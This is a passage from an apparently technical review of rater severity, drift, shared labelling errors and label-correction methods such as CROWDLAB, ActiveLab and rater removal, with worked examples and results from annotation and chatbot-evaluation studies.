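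Published split-half figures often test the result combined across raters, which can be stable even when the estimates for individual raters are mostly noise. *BRIGHTER* (2025), a collection of emotion datasets in 28 languages, divides each item's labels into random sets and counts how often the sets lead to the same class. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on advertising in chatbot answers, splits the data in half and compares people's overall preferences among four ad positions between the halves.

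In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether raters' individual habits carry over to new items. They used VariErr, in which four raters labelled and explained each item. They trained a classifier on half of the items and tested whether it could identify the raters on the other half. It was right 57.3% of the time from one label and its explanation, and 96.4% of the time from an average of fifty such pairs, compared with 25% for guessing. The explanations also reveal a person's writing style, so these figures do not show that severity was equally stable.

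Both halves can agree on a wrong estimate. If a rater always receives the hardest items and the model treats this as harshness, the same error will appear in both halves. Random halves also mix early and late labels, which hides changes over time. Comparing the first half of each rater's work with the second can reveal a change in one rater relative to the others.

### Shuffling the raters' identities

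Even if all raters were alike, their estimated offsets would differ by chance. A permutation test estimates how much by randomly swapping the raters' names among the labels on each item, refitting the model, and recording the spread of the offsets. Repeating this a few thousand times gives a distribution of spreads to compare with the real one.

The table above shows why this is useful. Real differences between raters more than double the spread when each rater has twenty labels, but raise it only from 0.79 to 0.87 when each has two. An increase that small is easy to miss in a small pool of raters.

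Chen and colleagues shuffled rater identities 5,000 times to estimate how much raters' writing habits would appear to differ by chance. The actual differences were much larger, both in VariErr and in a second dataset on whether sentences are paraphrases.

Rater names should be shuffled only within an item, because shuffling them between items would mix differences in item quality with differences between raters. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of discrimination by AI agents, proves that shuffling within matched sets gives exact p-values when the shuffled labels make no difference to the scores. It also warns against statistics that shuffling cannot change. For example, the gap between an item's highest and lowest scores stays the same no matter who gave them, so a test based on it would never find an effect.

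A statistically significant result shows that scores depend on who gave them, but not whether the difference comes from error or opinion. In a large dataset, even a trivial difference can be significant.

### Comparing raters with anchor items

The last check uses anchors that were kept out of the fitting. It compares each rater's average deviation from the trusted scores on those anchors with the offset the model estimated. A large mismatch for one rater suggests that the model has not separated that person's habits from the quality of the items they rated.

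A mismatch in the same direction for every rater suggests a shared error. The model's offsets may average zero by convention, but if the raters score the anchors 0.4 points too low on average, the pool as a whole is harsh. If 30 raters each scored five different anchors, their scores would give the average bias of the pool they came from to within about 0.12 points, assuming the variances used above.

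Anchors with obvious answers are less informative. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated the similarity of pairs of answers from 1 to 5, and 46 of the 48 ratings of identical pairs were a 5. This shows that the raters were paying attention, but a harsh rater would also give identical answers a 5.

In the same project, raters saw some pairs again after a delay, in reverse order. They repeated their exact score for overall similarity in 16 of 24 cases and were never off by more than a point. These repeats measure how consistent raters are but not how severe they are.

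*Play Favorites* (2025), a study of whether language models favour their own answers, compared its human raters with a more expert team on 210 random items. A random sample includes the ordinary and borderline cases where rater severity matters. Agreement among raters is a poor substitute for this comparison, as the study also shows. All three raters agreed 81% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.28, partly because most labels fell into the same few categories. Experts can also share a misreading, especially if they learned the task from the same guidelines.

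### When all raters make the same error

If every rater's score for item *i* contains the same error $c_i$, the simple model of a score becomes

$$y_{ij} = (q_i + c_i) + r_j + e_{ij}$$

An error shared by the raters always appears together with the quality being measured, so the model's estimate of the quality is the sum of both. Agreement looks high, and the first four checks can all succeed. A consistent gap between the raters' labels and either the anchors or labels collected another way is the sign of a shared error.

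Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, looked for such an error in judgements of whether a summary is faithful to its source. Under the usual rule, one unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful. They suspected that people instead accept a summary when most of its sentences are supported.

The study's four benchmarks have one human label per summary, so five language models judged each sentence. Each summary was then scored by both the minimum and the mean of its sentence labels. The minimum follows the strict rule, and the mean gives partial credit. For a summary with two supported sentences and one unsupported one, the minimum is 0 and the mean is 0.67. If people follow the rule, their labels should correlate better with the minimum than with the mean.

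| Benchmark | Models for which the mean correlated better | "Faithful" summaries in which all five models found an error | Sentences flagged by all five that a person confirmed as errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 5 of 5 | 14% | 24 of 27 |
| AggreFact-Other | 5 of 5 | 40% | 22 of 28 |
| AggreFact-CNN | 3 of 5 | 2% | 10 of 13 |
| DiverSumm | 3 of 5 | 7% | 5 of 10 |

Mistakes by the language models could also explain the correlations, because one false alarm changes the minimum from 1 to 0 but lowers the mean only a little. Zhang and colleagues calculated the error rate above which this alone would reverse the result. It was 17.5% of sentences for AggreFact-CNN and 32.2% for AggreFact-Other, and on the other two benchmarks no error rate below 50% would reverse it. In a manual check of 492 sentences, all five models stayed below these limits.

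The evidence is strongest for HaluEval, where the best model's correlation with human labels was 0.47 using the mean and 0.39 using the minimum, each with a margin of about 0.01. On AggreFact-Other, the margins were wider than most of the gaps. Some of the confirmed errors, especially in HaluEval, were stray website text, which raters may have ignored.

A small gap between the mean's correlation and the minimum's doesn't show that labels are free of this bias. In a simulation based on AggreFact-CNN, the mean's correlation was only 0.03 higher, even though 60% of the labels followed a lenient rule that accepted any summary with at least half its sentences supported. Having people judge each sentence separately would avoid the problem, because a fixed rule could then combine their answers.

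The way a project presents the task can also cause a shared error. For *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) relabelled four sets of photographs. At least 11 people chose a class for each object after seeing a proposed class. To test whether the proposal influenced them, the researchers also collected a small set of labels without one. The table shows how much more often people chose the proposed class when they could see it.

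| Images | Effect of the proposal | Effect left after correction |
|---|---|---|
| COCO, kitchen objects | +16.8 points | +7.2 |
| Pascal VOC | +7.0 | +3.2 |
| Cityscapes | +6.1 | +5.5 |
| COCO, animals | +4.5 | +3.5 |
| KITTI | −1.8 | −1.5 |

Adding raters or correcting for individual raters would not help, because the proposal influences the whole pool. Penquitt and colleagues corrected the label shares directly, which removed over half of the effect for kitchen objects and Pascal VOC but much less elsewhere. Even for kitchen objects, the correction brought the full distribution of labels only 9% closer to the one without proposals, on a standard measure of distance.

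When expert reviewers judged that an object probably did not belong to a class, the crowd's labels also still gave that class an average probability of 17–29%, depending on the dataset. Ordinary mistakes could explain some of this. The labels collected without proposals are better evidence of the bias because they isolate its cause. A project can run the same test by hiding the proposal from a random group of raters.

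### When standards drift

Suppose a rater becomes a point harsher halfway through a project. A model with one offset per rater will estimate the rater's average harshness across the two periods, so early items will look half a point too good and late ones half a point too bad, creating a false gap of one point. Comparing early and late labels can reveal this if the other raters have stayed the same. If all the raters become harsher together, the items will seem to have got worse, and the only way to tell the difference is to have some of the same items rated again over time.

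Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, found such a shared drift in Chatbot Arena. Visitors to the site write a prompt and see answers from two unnamed chatbots. They can vote for either answer, call it a tie, or say that both are bad. A simple model of that last choice is

$$\text{both bad if } \max(q_a, q_b) < r$$

where $q_a$ and $q_b$ are the perceived qualities of the two answers and $r$ is the voter's standard. Raising $r$ produces more "both are bad" votes without changing which answer is better.

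To separate voters' standards from the quality of the chatbots, the researchers used 1,260,967 votes on chatbots whose versions did not change between May 2023 and August 2024. They fitted

$$\text{BothBad}_{ipt} = \alpha_p + \beta\,\text{Months}_t + \mathbf{x}_i'\gamma + \varepsilon_{ipt}$$

Here $\alpha_p$ is a separate constant for each of the 2,231 pairs of chatbots, so $\beta$ measures the monthly change in votes on the same pair. In versions of the model that adjust for the prompt, $\mathbf{x}_i$ holds its features, such as language and difficulty.

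| Comparison | Monthly change in "both are bad" votes (points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Same pair of chatbots | +1.71 | 0.18 |
| Same pair, easy English prompts only | +1.30 | 0.17 |
| Same pair, between changes to the website | +1.03 | 0.31 |
| Same voter over time | +1.90 | 0.13 |
| Same voter on the same pair | +2.30 | 0.68 |
| Voters' first recorded votes, by month of arrival | +1.25 | 0.13 |

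These changes are large compared with the average share of "both are bad" votes, which was 17.1%. A changing crowd can't explain the whole rise, because the share also rose for the same voter. Newcomers also arrived with higher standards, as their first votes show. In 14 pairs with many votes in both years, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, and it rose in every pair.

The raw totals did not show that raters' standards had risen. "Both are bad" made up 19.4% of all votes on the site in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024, because better chatbots had offset the higher standards.

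Choices between answers were more stable. Among 2024 votes that picked a winner, the stronger chatbot's share changed by 0.00 points a month, with a standard error of 0.13. That share had fallen during the first months of the data, when there were few votes, so the evidence for a stable ranking comes mainly from 2024.

Harder prompts may be part of the explanation. The data contain no prompt text, and for prompts that recurred often the estimate was +1.61 with a standard error of 0.96, which is too uncertain to confirm this or rule it out. Voters might also have become better at spotting flaws rather than raising their standards, and both would look the same in the votes. The identifiers come from internet addresses, so one "voter" may be several people.

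Chen and colleagues also used the unchanged chatbots to correct the drift. For each of 18 chatbots, they estimated monthly changes from pairs that did not include it and subtracted them from its results. This reduced the average trend from +1.40 to +0.19 points a month. Other projects could do the same by mixing a fixed set of anchors into the work every month. Fixed answers to fixed prompts would be better anchors than the chatbots in this study, which kept receiving new prompts. If the aim is to measure how satisfied people are now, however, the correction would remove the effect of their higher standards, which is part of what is being measured.

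### When the effect depends on the item

A single offset assumes that a rater is equally harsh on everything. *MOS-Bias* (Ren, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that this assumption fails for groups of listeners who scored speech recordings from 1 to 5. Men gave an average score of 2.988 and women 2.886, but the gap was not always 0.102. The last column shows what would remain after subtracting 0.102 from all the men's scores.

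| Average score of the recording | Men's scores minus women's | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0.167 | 0.065 |
| 2–3 | 0.124 | 0.022 |
| 3–4 | 0.097 | −0.005 |
| 4–5 | 0.030 | −0.072 |

The correction is too small for the worst recordings and reverses the gap for the best. Ren and colleagues note that scores near 5 have little room to differ, which may explain the small gap there. A constant severity in a Rasch model would also shrink the gap near 5, but it should shrink the gap near 1 as well, where the gap was largest. The gap falls roughly in a straight line as scores rise, so adding a slope for each group might capture most of it.

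The differences are small, and their statistical significance is probably overstated. The test treats all 39,365 scores as independent, but scores from one listener are all affected by that person's severity. If there were 150 men and 150 women whose severities had a standard deviation of 0.5, this alone would give the gap between the groups a standard error of about 0.06.

Rater effects can also depend on an item's subject. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) compared nine language models with human raters of hate speech. The models differed from people in overall severity and in how their ratings changed with the group a comment targeted. An overall offset would correct only the first difference.

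If a rater's severity varies with item quality or topic, the residuals (the differences between actual and predicted scores) should show a pattern. Analysts can look for it by plotting each rater's residuals against item quality and comparing the rater's average residuals across topics. Noise alone can create a slope in the plot, so they also need the same plot from simulated raters with constant severity for comparison. The simulated votes that Han and colleagues used to test Dawid-Skene serve the same purpose for categorical labels.

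### When a rater's state changes

A rater's judgement may also change with tiredness, stress or recent experience. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that long exposure to distressing material could lead people to prefer chatbot answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support. If a share $f$ of the labels come from people in this state, and it raises their chance of choosing such an answer by $\delta$, the overall chance becomes

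$$\bar{p} = p_0 + f\delta$$

where $p_0$ is the chance without the effect. With $f = 0.2$ and $\delta = 0.15$, a 50% preference becomes 53%. Adding raters who work under the same conditions would leave this shift in place, and a reward model could learn it.

This is a hypothesis, and its authors have not tested it on data. The evidence that annotation work causes distress comes mostly from content moderation, and little of it concerns people who compare chatbot answers. The most direct prediction is that raters' preferences change as their exposure grows, but testing it requires records that companies keep private.

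The proposed pilot study would compare the emotional style of three versions of one open language model on 200 prompts, to see whether the measures of style are reliable. It would not test the cause either, because the models' answers could differ for many reasons unrelated to the raters' state.

The Chatbot Arena study tested one short-lived influence, whether seeing a strong chatbot made a voter's next verdict harsher. The researchers could check this because the site chooses which chatbots a voter sees. They found no such effect. For every 100 points the chatbot was stronger on the site's rating scale, the chance of a "both are bad" vote changed by −0.11 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.09. This result is little evidence about stress or fatigue, which build up over hours or weeks.

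A state effect appears as a change in how one rater labels items that follows the length of the session or the material just seen, and that persists after adjusting for the current item. Randomising the order of items makes this effect easier to detect. Without randomisation, a change in the items can look like a change in the rater, for example when the most distressing cases come last.

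## Correcting, relabelling and removing data

Removing an unusual rater's labels suits only one of the five problems that the checks commonly reveal, though researchers often do it.

| What the checks show | What to do |
|---|---|
| A rater is harsh or lenient, but consistently so | Correct the scores and keep them |
| A rater is erratic, but better than chance | Give that rater's labels less weight |
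| A rater's labels don't depend on the item | Remove the rater |
| An item's label is still uncertain after correction | Ask another person to label it |
| Many raters share the same confusion | Rewrite the instructions and relabel the affected items |

If careful raters may rightly disagree, corrections should cover only how people use the scale.

### Harsh raters and erratic raters

Suppose rater B scores 2 points lower than rater A on both answers that they share.

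| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 5 | 6 | – |
| Rater B | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Raw mean | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Mean without B | 5 | 6 | – |
| Mean after adding 2 to B's scores | 5 | 6 | 7 |

Answers 2 and 3 have the same raw mean. Dropping B leaves answer 3 without a score, while correcting B's scores shows that answer 3 is probably the best of the three.

Dropping a harsh rater also reduces precision when every item has other raters. If three people score an item and their noise has a standard deviation of 1, the average of the three corrected scores has a standard error of 0.58, compared with 0.71 for the average of the two remaining scores. Even if the harsh rater's offset is estimated from only two other items of known quality, the corrected average has a standard error of 0.62.

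An erratic rater has no constant offset to subtract, so the remedy is to give their scores less weight. Suppose one rater's noise has a standard deviation of 1 and another's has a standard deviation of 2. Averaging their scores equally gives a standard error of 1.12, which is worse than using the first rater alone (1.00). The best weights are proportional to one over the noise variance, here 4 to 1, and they reduce the error to 0.89, so giving the erratic rater less weight is better than either removing their scores or counting them equally.

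For categorical labels, Dawid-Skene does this weighting automatically. If a rater says "no" 90% of the time whatever the item, each of their labels multiplies the odds by 1 and so doesn't change the result. Removing this rater matters mainly for majority votes, plain averages and counts of opinion, where their uninformative labels would count in full.

### When many raters share a confusion

*Beyond Majority Voting* groups unclear guidelines, badly defined categories, missing context and poor work by raters as problems of annotation design. Confusion matrices can help to separate poor work from the other three. If only one rater labels sarcasm as friendly, the problem is probably the rater, but if most raters do, it is probably the instructions.

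*Expanding and Analyzing ODAQ* (2025) reports on listening tests with 42 people. The tests included deliberately degraded recordings, called anchors. One group of listeners scored muffled recordings much lower when they served as anchors than when they appeared among other muffled recordings. The researchers attribute this to the group's training, which had mentioned "anchors", a term from the international standard for these tests. Correcting for each listener's severity would not help, because the error depended on the recording's role. The remedy is to change the training and collect the affected scores again.

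### Filtering by score or agreement

Many projects keep only the items that score above a threshold. If the scores are raw, the selection depends partly on who rated each item. Suppose a project keeps answers that score at least 6. The answers have an average quality of 5, both quality and noise have a standard deviation of 1, and each answer has one rater.

| Rater | Share kept using raw scores | Share kept after correction |
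|---|---|---|
| Lenient by 1 point | 50% | 24% |
| Harsh by 1 point | 8% | 24% |

The two raters saw equally good answers, but filtering on raw scores keeps about six times as many from the lenient rater. After correction, a raw 6 from the lenient rater becomes a 5 and fails, while a raw 5 from the harsh rater becomes a 6 and passes.

Correction does not remove noise, however. The answers that pass have an average corrected score of 6.8 but an average quality of only 5.9, because some passed with ratings that were too high by chance. Rating the answers near the threshold a second time would catch some of these.

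Filtering on raw agreement has a similar fault. Suppose a project keeps an item if its two scores are within a point of each other, and the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 0.5. The project will keep 84% of items if the two raters are equally severe, but 8% of the same items if their severities differ by 2 points.

Filtering images by their number of labels can also mislead. In *CleanPatrick* (2025), a benchmark for methods that find faults in image datasets, the annotation platform kept adding raters to an image until they reached a consensus, so images with many labels were the most ambiguous. Setting a minimum of up to ten labels per image did not change the ranking of the methods, but a higher minimum would mostly select hard cases.

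### CROWDLAB: choosing which items to relabel

A project that can afford a few hundred extra labels should spend them on the items most likely to be wrong. Goh, Tkachenko and Mueller (2022), in *CROWDLAB*, rank items by combining the raters' labels with a classifier's prediction. The probability that item *i* belongs to category *k* is a weighted average:

$$p_i(k) = \frac{w_M\,m_i(k) + \sum_j w_j\,p_{ij}(k)}{w_M + \sum_j w_j}$$

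Here $m_i(k)$ is the classifier's probability for the category. It must come from a copy of the classifier that did not train on the item, because a copy that did may repeat the existing label. Each rater's label also becomes a set of probabilities. The category the rater chose gets $P$, the average rate at which raters agree with the majority, and the other categories share the remaining probability equally.

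The weights compare each rater and the classifier with a crude baseline:

$$w_j = 1 - \frac{1-s_j}{1-A}, \qquad w_M = \left(1 - \frac{1-a_M}{1-A}\right)\sqrt{\bar{n}}$$

- $s_j$ is how often rater *j* agrees with others on the same items.
- $a_M$ is how often the classifier agrees with the majority.
- $A$ is how often one would agree with the majority by always choosing the most common category.
- $\bar{n}$ is the average number of labels per item.

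Suppose $A$ is 0.6. If a rater agrees with colleagues 90% of the time, the rater's weight is 1 − 0.1/0.4, or 0.75. If the classifier agrees with the majority 80% of the time and items have 2.25 labels on average, its weight is 0.5 × 1.5, also 0.75.

Suppose this rater alone labels an item and says yes, $P$ is 0.9, and the classifier gives yes a 5% chance. The combined probability of yes is (0.9 + 0.05)/2, or 0.475, so the item belongs near the top of the relabelling list. If four such raters had said yes, the probability would be 0.73. The classifier therefore matters most for items with few labels.

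Goh and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 small photographs labelled by 511 people, and deliberately included the least accurate raters. The table, calculated from the published results, shows how many of the labels each method ranked as least reliable were wrong. About 4% of all the labels were wrong.

| Ranking by | Weaker classifier: lowest 100 | Lowest 500 | Stronger classifier: lowest 100 | Lowest 500 |
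|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between raters | 26% | 19% | 25% | 17% |
| Classifier alone | 79% | 42% | 87% | 51% |
| CROWDLAB | 73% | 49% | 83% | 55% |
| CROWDLAB without individual rater weights | 75% | 49% | 83% | 56% |

The classifier alone was better for the first 100 labels, and CROWDLAB was better for the first 500. Individual rater weights made almost no difference to the ranking. They helped somewhat on the paper's other measures, but Goh and colleagues call the loss from dropping the weights surprisingly small. Most of the benefit came from deciding how much to trust the classifier and from counting the labels on each item.

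The paper compares CROWDLAB with older methods by lift, which is the error rate among the flagged labels divided by the overall error rate. For the lowest 100 labels and the weaker classifier, the lift is 17.8 for CROWDLAB, 15.9 for GLAD and 13.3 for Dawid-Skene. The paper says that every method ranked the same labels, but the lifts for GLAD and Dawid-Skene correspond to whole numbers of images only if around 5.5% of the labels they ranked were wrong. That is a higher overall error rate than CROWDLAB's figures imply, and a higher rate lowers the lift. Of the lowest 100 labels, 87 were wrong for GLAD, 73 for CROWDLAB and 72 for Dawid-Skene, so these results don't establish that CROWDLAB finds errors better than GLAD does.

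A classifier added little when each image had about 50 labels. With the weaker classifier, CROWDLAB found 34 errors among its 100 lowest-scored labels, and plain agreement found 34 among its own.

Cleanlab's tutorial *Estimate Consensus and Annotator Quality for Data Labeled by Multiple Annotators* demonstrates CROWDLAB, a method the company developed, on simulated sparse data. Fifty raters each label about a tenth of 300 items, and five of the raters are much worse than the rest. Majority vote is right on 85.8% of items and CROWDLAB on 98.0%. Three of CROWDLAB's six errors are among the 15 items with the lowest scores, so relabelling those items, 5% of the data, could fix half the errors. The simulated categories are easy for a classifier to learn, which favours CROWDLAB.

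### When another label is worth buying

An item can be uncertain because it has too few labels or because people will always disagree about it, and another label helps much more in the first case. Goh and Mueller (2023), in *ActiveLab*, found that CROWDLAB's scores work poorly for choosing what to label next, since people end up relabelling items that many raters have already disputed. To fix this, they add to the average an imaginary rater who gives every category the same probability. This lowers an item's score far more when it has one label than when it has ten.

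Suppose there are ten categories, all weights are equal, $P$ is 0.9 and the classifier gives "cat" a 50% chance for each of two photographs. Seven of ten raters labelled the first photograph "cat", as did the only rater of the second. CROWDLAB scores these labels 0.62 and 0.70, so it would put the first photograph, where raters disagreed, ahead for relabelling. ActiveLab scores them 0.58 and 0.50, so it would choose the second, which has only one label. ActiveLab also scores items that have no labels yet, so a team can use the scores to decide whether to get another label for an old item or label a new one.

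*Deep Active Re-Labeling* (2026) argues that asking the same expert to relabel an item can stand in for asking several people when the budget is small. Relabelling by the same expert can correct momentary slips but not misunderstandings, so a different rater is safer if one is available.

### Learning corrections from rater features

The label quality model learns what kinds of mistakes different raters make, whereas CROWDLAB gives each rater a single weight. In *An Instance-Dependent Simulation Framework for Learning with Label Noise*, Gu, Masotto and colleagues (2021) train the model, a small neural network, on a small set of items that have both an ordinary label and a trusted one. It learns to predict the trusted label from the ordinary label, an image classifier's output, and features of the rater such as experience, past accuracy and confusion matrix. It might learn, for example, that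 inexperienced raters confuse two breeds of dog.

The network then predicts the true label of every item in the dataset. The final training label is a mixture of the prediction and the original label:

$$\tilde{y}_i = \gamma\,\hat{y}_i + (1-\gamma)\,y_i$$

where $\hat{y}_i$ is the network's prediction as a set of probabilities, $y_i$ is the original label, and $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.5$, an item labelled "cat" that the network considers 80% likely to be a dog becomes 60% cat and 40% dog.

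In the tests, 10% of the training items had trusted labels, and the comparison models had access to the same labels. The table shows accuracy on new images at the highest noise level for each dataset.

| Dataset | Wrong labels | Ordinary training | With the label quality model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 (ten kinds of object) | 48% | 62.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR100 (a hundred kinds) | 43% | 47.3% | 51.3% |
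| PatchCamelyon (tissue scans) | 23% | 72.9% | 77.6% |
| Cats and dogs | 29% | 82.0% | 85.8% |

The gains were smaller with less noise. On CIFAR10 with 11% wrong labels, accuracy rose from 84.1% to 85.6%. The gain on tissue scans may be overstated, because elsewhere in the paper the same kind of model reached 75.7% without any trusted labels. At the lowest noise level, that simpler training reached 82.1%, compared with 80.0% for the label quality model.

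The main limitation is that Gu and colleagues used neural networks as raters, with the number of training rounds, for example, standing in for a person's experience. The simulated labels resembled human labels more than labels with random errors did, but the experiment doesn't show that the features companies record about real raters would predict mistakes as well as the simulated raters' features did.

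*Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of training classifiers on six datasets labelled by real crowds, where the true labels were known. Several methods that model the raters beat majority vote on F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms. None significantly improved both F1 and calibration, meaning how well stated probabilities match actual error rates, and the best methods on F1 tended to be poorly calibrated. A project that uses such a model to choose items for relabelling should therefore first check the model's probabilities on trusted labels.

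### Correcting training labels and test labels

Correcting training labels can improve a model, while correcting test labels changes only the standard for judging it. Akrami and Gamper tried both with models that predict people's 1-to-5 ratings of speech quality. They corrected a rater's scores only if that person had rated at least five samples.

| Labels corrected | Correction | Correlation with ratings | Typical error |
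|---|---|---|---|
| Training | None | 0.756 | 0.611 |
| Training | Offset | 0.759 | 0.608 |
| Training | Straight line | 0.754 | 0.603 |
| Test | None | 0.770 | 0.586 |
| Test | Offset | 0.800 | 0.535 |
| Test | Straight line | 0.798 | 0.392 |

Correcting the training labels had little chance to help, because only 8,190 of the 143,731 training samples had rater identifiers, while every test sample had them. The two halves of the table also use different models, so the experiment does not show that correcting test labels is more valuable than correcting training labels.

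The lowest error in the table is also weak evidence that the corrected labels are more accurate. The offset and straight-line corrections give nearly the same correlation on the test labels, so the drop in error from 0.535 to 0.392 must come mainly from a change in the level or spread of the corrected ratings. Fitting a straight line to noisy ratings pulls them towards the average, which can bring them closer to a model's predictions without making them more accurate. Akrami and Gamper describe their results as preliminary and say that they would need more labels per sample to tell whether the correction had reduced noise.

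A separate check gives better support. For samples with at least ten raters, it compared each rater's corrected ratings with the average of other raters whose scores were not used in the correction. Both corrections brought most raters closer to that average.

The minimum of five samples is a crude form of shrinkage, since it applies no correction at four samples and a full one at five. With the variances from the shrinkage example, an offset estimated from five labels has a typical error of 0.45, only slightly below the 0.50 from ignoring the rater's habits. Shrinkage would increase the correction gradually as the rater's labels accumulate.

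Researchers can also use rater differences in training without removing them. Ren and colleagues trained a speech-quality model to predict men's scores, women's scores and the overall average together. Its predictions of the overall average had a mean squared error of 0.239, compared with 0.290 for a model trained only on that average.

### Relabelling preferences and retraining

PEBS, which shrinks each rater's offset and slope, cannot by itself change which of two answers a rater is predicted to prefer. Raj therefore relabelled pairs of chatbot answers from PRISM using the corrected rewards, then trained new language models on those pairs with direct preference optimisation. This method teaches a model to favour the preferred answers without a separate reward model.

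The test pairs came from the 20% of people whose data was not used in training. The share of pairs predicted correctly rose by 8.81 percentage points for Llama-3-8B-Instruct in a single run. For Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, it rose by an average of 12.90 points over seven runs (95% confidence interval 11.97 to 13.82).

These are large gains, but rater correction may not be the cause. Because PEBS almost always keeps a rater's two answers in the same order, relabelling with corrected or uncorrected rewards would produce nearly the same preferences. The improvement could come from replacing people's noisy choices with the reward model's smoother predictions, unless the size of the reward gap also affected training. Relabelling the same pairs with uncorrected rewards would distinguish between the two explanations. More runs of the same experiment would not, because they only measure how much the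 result varies by chance.

### Removing raters

A rule that removes the most extreme 5% of raters will remove people even when every rater is sound. Suppose 100 equally sound raters give 20 labels each, with noise of standard deviation 1. About five of them will be more than 0.44 points from the average by chance, and the rule will remove them. If 20 of the 100 were clicking at random, the same rule would keep at least 15 of those 20. A cutoff in points avoids both problems if it allows for the uncertainty of each estimate. For example, a project might review only raters whose offset is clearly larger than 1 point, and some projects would have no such raters.

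In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested removing raters from two datasets in which earlier checks had identified the spammers. One was DICES 350, where 19 of the 123 raters of chatbot safety were spammers. The other was a survey of crowd workers about their jobs, where 40 of the 207 respondents were spammers. They ranked people by MACE, by average kappa with other raters, and by CrowdTruth, an agreement-based score that allows for ambiguous items, then removed the lowest-ranked people a few at a time.

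On the survey, no method classified raters more accurately than removing nobody, so at least half of the people removed were genuine, whatever the cutoff. On DICES 350, MACE and kappa did better than removing nobody, but only while they removed less than 10% of raters. Every method eventually moved the average labels away from those of the genuine raters. Fleisig and colleagues recommend removing less than 5% of raters, which limits the damage but doesn't show that the lowest 5% are bad raters.

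The methods failed partly because they test for random answers. Most real spammers had answer patterns like everyone else's, and the ones who stood out gave nearly the same answer every time. Suppose 90 of 100 raters call a phrase harmless and ten recognise it as an insult to their community. Each of the ten agrees with only 9% of the other raters, while a spammer who always clicks "harmless" agrees with 90%. Removing the raters with the lowest agreement would delete the community's view and keep the spammer.

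*NUTMEG* (2025) reports the same danger in simulations, where standard rater models could make good raters look poor because one group systematically disagreed with another. Its own model estimates majority and minority labels separately, and it recovered both even when the minority accounted for a quarter of the data. The model still cannot reliably distinguish disagreement from spam when an item has too few minority raters.

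It is therefore important to have evidence from outside the disputed labels before removing a rater. Time spent on each item can reveal careless clicking, and repeated items can reveal unstable answers. The MIT lecture notes *Dataset Creation and Curation* recommend mixing in items with known answers, which can also expose raters who copy from each other. These items should have answers that all the relevant groups accept. If doubts remain, the project can run its analysis with and without the suspected raters and report both results.

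### What to release

A dataset should include the raw labels, the rater identifiers and the corrected labels side by side. The table shows a possible format, with offsets from the shrinkage example.

| Item | Rater | Raw score | Estimated offset | Typical error of offset | Corrected score | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | R042 | 3 | −1.25 | 0.20 | 4.25 | Kept |
| 17 | R108 | 3 | −0.50 | 0.41 | 3.50 | Kept |
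| 17 | R077 | 5 | – | – | – | Removed: gave 5 to all 60 items |

Publishing the raw scores lets other researchers fit a different model or study the differences that the correction removed. With only the corrected scores, they could not tell how much of each value came from the rater and how much from the model. Publishing the instructions, the order of the ratings and the code for the correction also helps.

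A dataset release should also include the labels from removed raters, with the reason for removal. Fleisig and colleagues considered 22 datasets for their study and found only two that still had both the spammers' answers and several labels per item. Researchers need both to test whether a filter removed spam or honest disagreement.

Anonymous identifiers do not fully protect raters, because a person's age, region and occupation together may reveal who they are. Researchers can publish the identifiers and share detailed personal information only under an agreement, since estimating a rater's severity doesn't require those details.

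## Choosing between models with corrected ratings

Many projects collect ratings to decide which of several AI systems is best. A harsh rater doesn't affect that decision if they are equally harsh on every system and score each one equally often. When either condition fails, we can use the simple model of a score to calculate how large the mistake will be.

### The bias in a comparison

Let $p_{jA}$ be the share of system A's ratings that came from rater *j*. The average of A's scores is then

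$$\bar{y}_A = Q_A + \sum_j p_{jA}\,r_j + \bar{e}_A$$

where $Q_A$ is the average quality of A's answers, $r_j$ is the rater's offset and $\bar{e}_A$ is the average noise. Subtracting the same expression for system B gives

$$\bar{y}_A - \bar{y}_B = (Q_A - Q_B) + \sum_j (p_{jA} - p_{jB})\,r_j + (\bar{e}_A - \bar{e}_B)$$

The first term is the true gap and the second is the bias from rater effects. In the earlier example of two equal systems, the lenient rater's share differed by 0.6 and the harsh rater's by −0.6, so the bias was (0.6 × 1) + (−0.6 × −1) = 1.2 points.

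The bias disappears when each rater supplies the same share of one system's ratings as of the other's. A crossed design guarantees this, as does any plan in which each rater scores equal numbers of answers from each system.

Correction subtracts an estimated offset from each score, so it changes the gap by the same sum, calculated with estimated offsets instead of true ones. A project can therefore use a table of who rated what to work out what a correction will do. If each rater has the same share of every system's ratings, subtracting offsets cannot change the order of the systems, however harsh some raters are. Shrunk offsets remove only part of the bias. With a shrinkage weight of five sixths, the correction in the example would remove, on average, 1 point of the 1.2-point bias.

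Random assignment makes the expected bias zero, but with few raters the actual bias can still be sizeable by chance. If ten random raters score system A, ten others score system B, and raters' severities have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the bias has a standard deviation of 0.22 points.

The formula also assumes that each rater is equally severe on all systems. If some raters favour system A, their average favouritism remains in the rating gap between systems even in a crossed design, and correcting for severity does not remove it.

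### OpenAI's summaries

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish report the most striking change in ranking. They reanalysed ratings that OpenAI collected to compare ways of summarising news articles. Fifteen trained raters scored the output of 19 systems on coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The "systems" included human-written summaries and a rule that copies an article's first three sentences.

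The table shows the leading AI systems under three kinds of score. T5 is a language model with 11 billion parameters. The supervised model learned from human-written summaries of articles from the same source, and the human-feedback models learned from a reward model.

| Scores | Leading AI systems, best first |
|---|---|
| Raw averages | T5, supervised, larger human-feedback model |
| Rasch-type model without rater terms | T5, larger human-feedback model, supervised |
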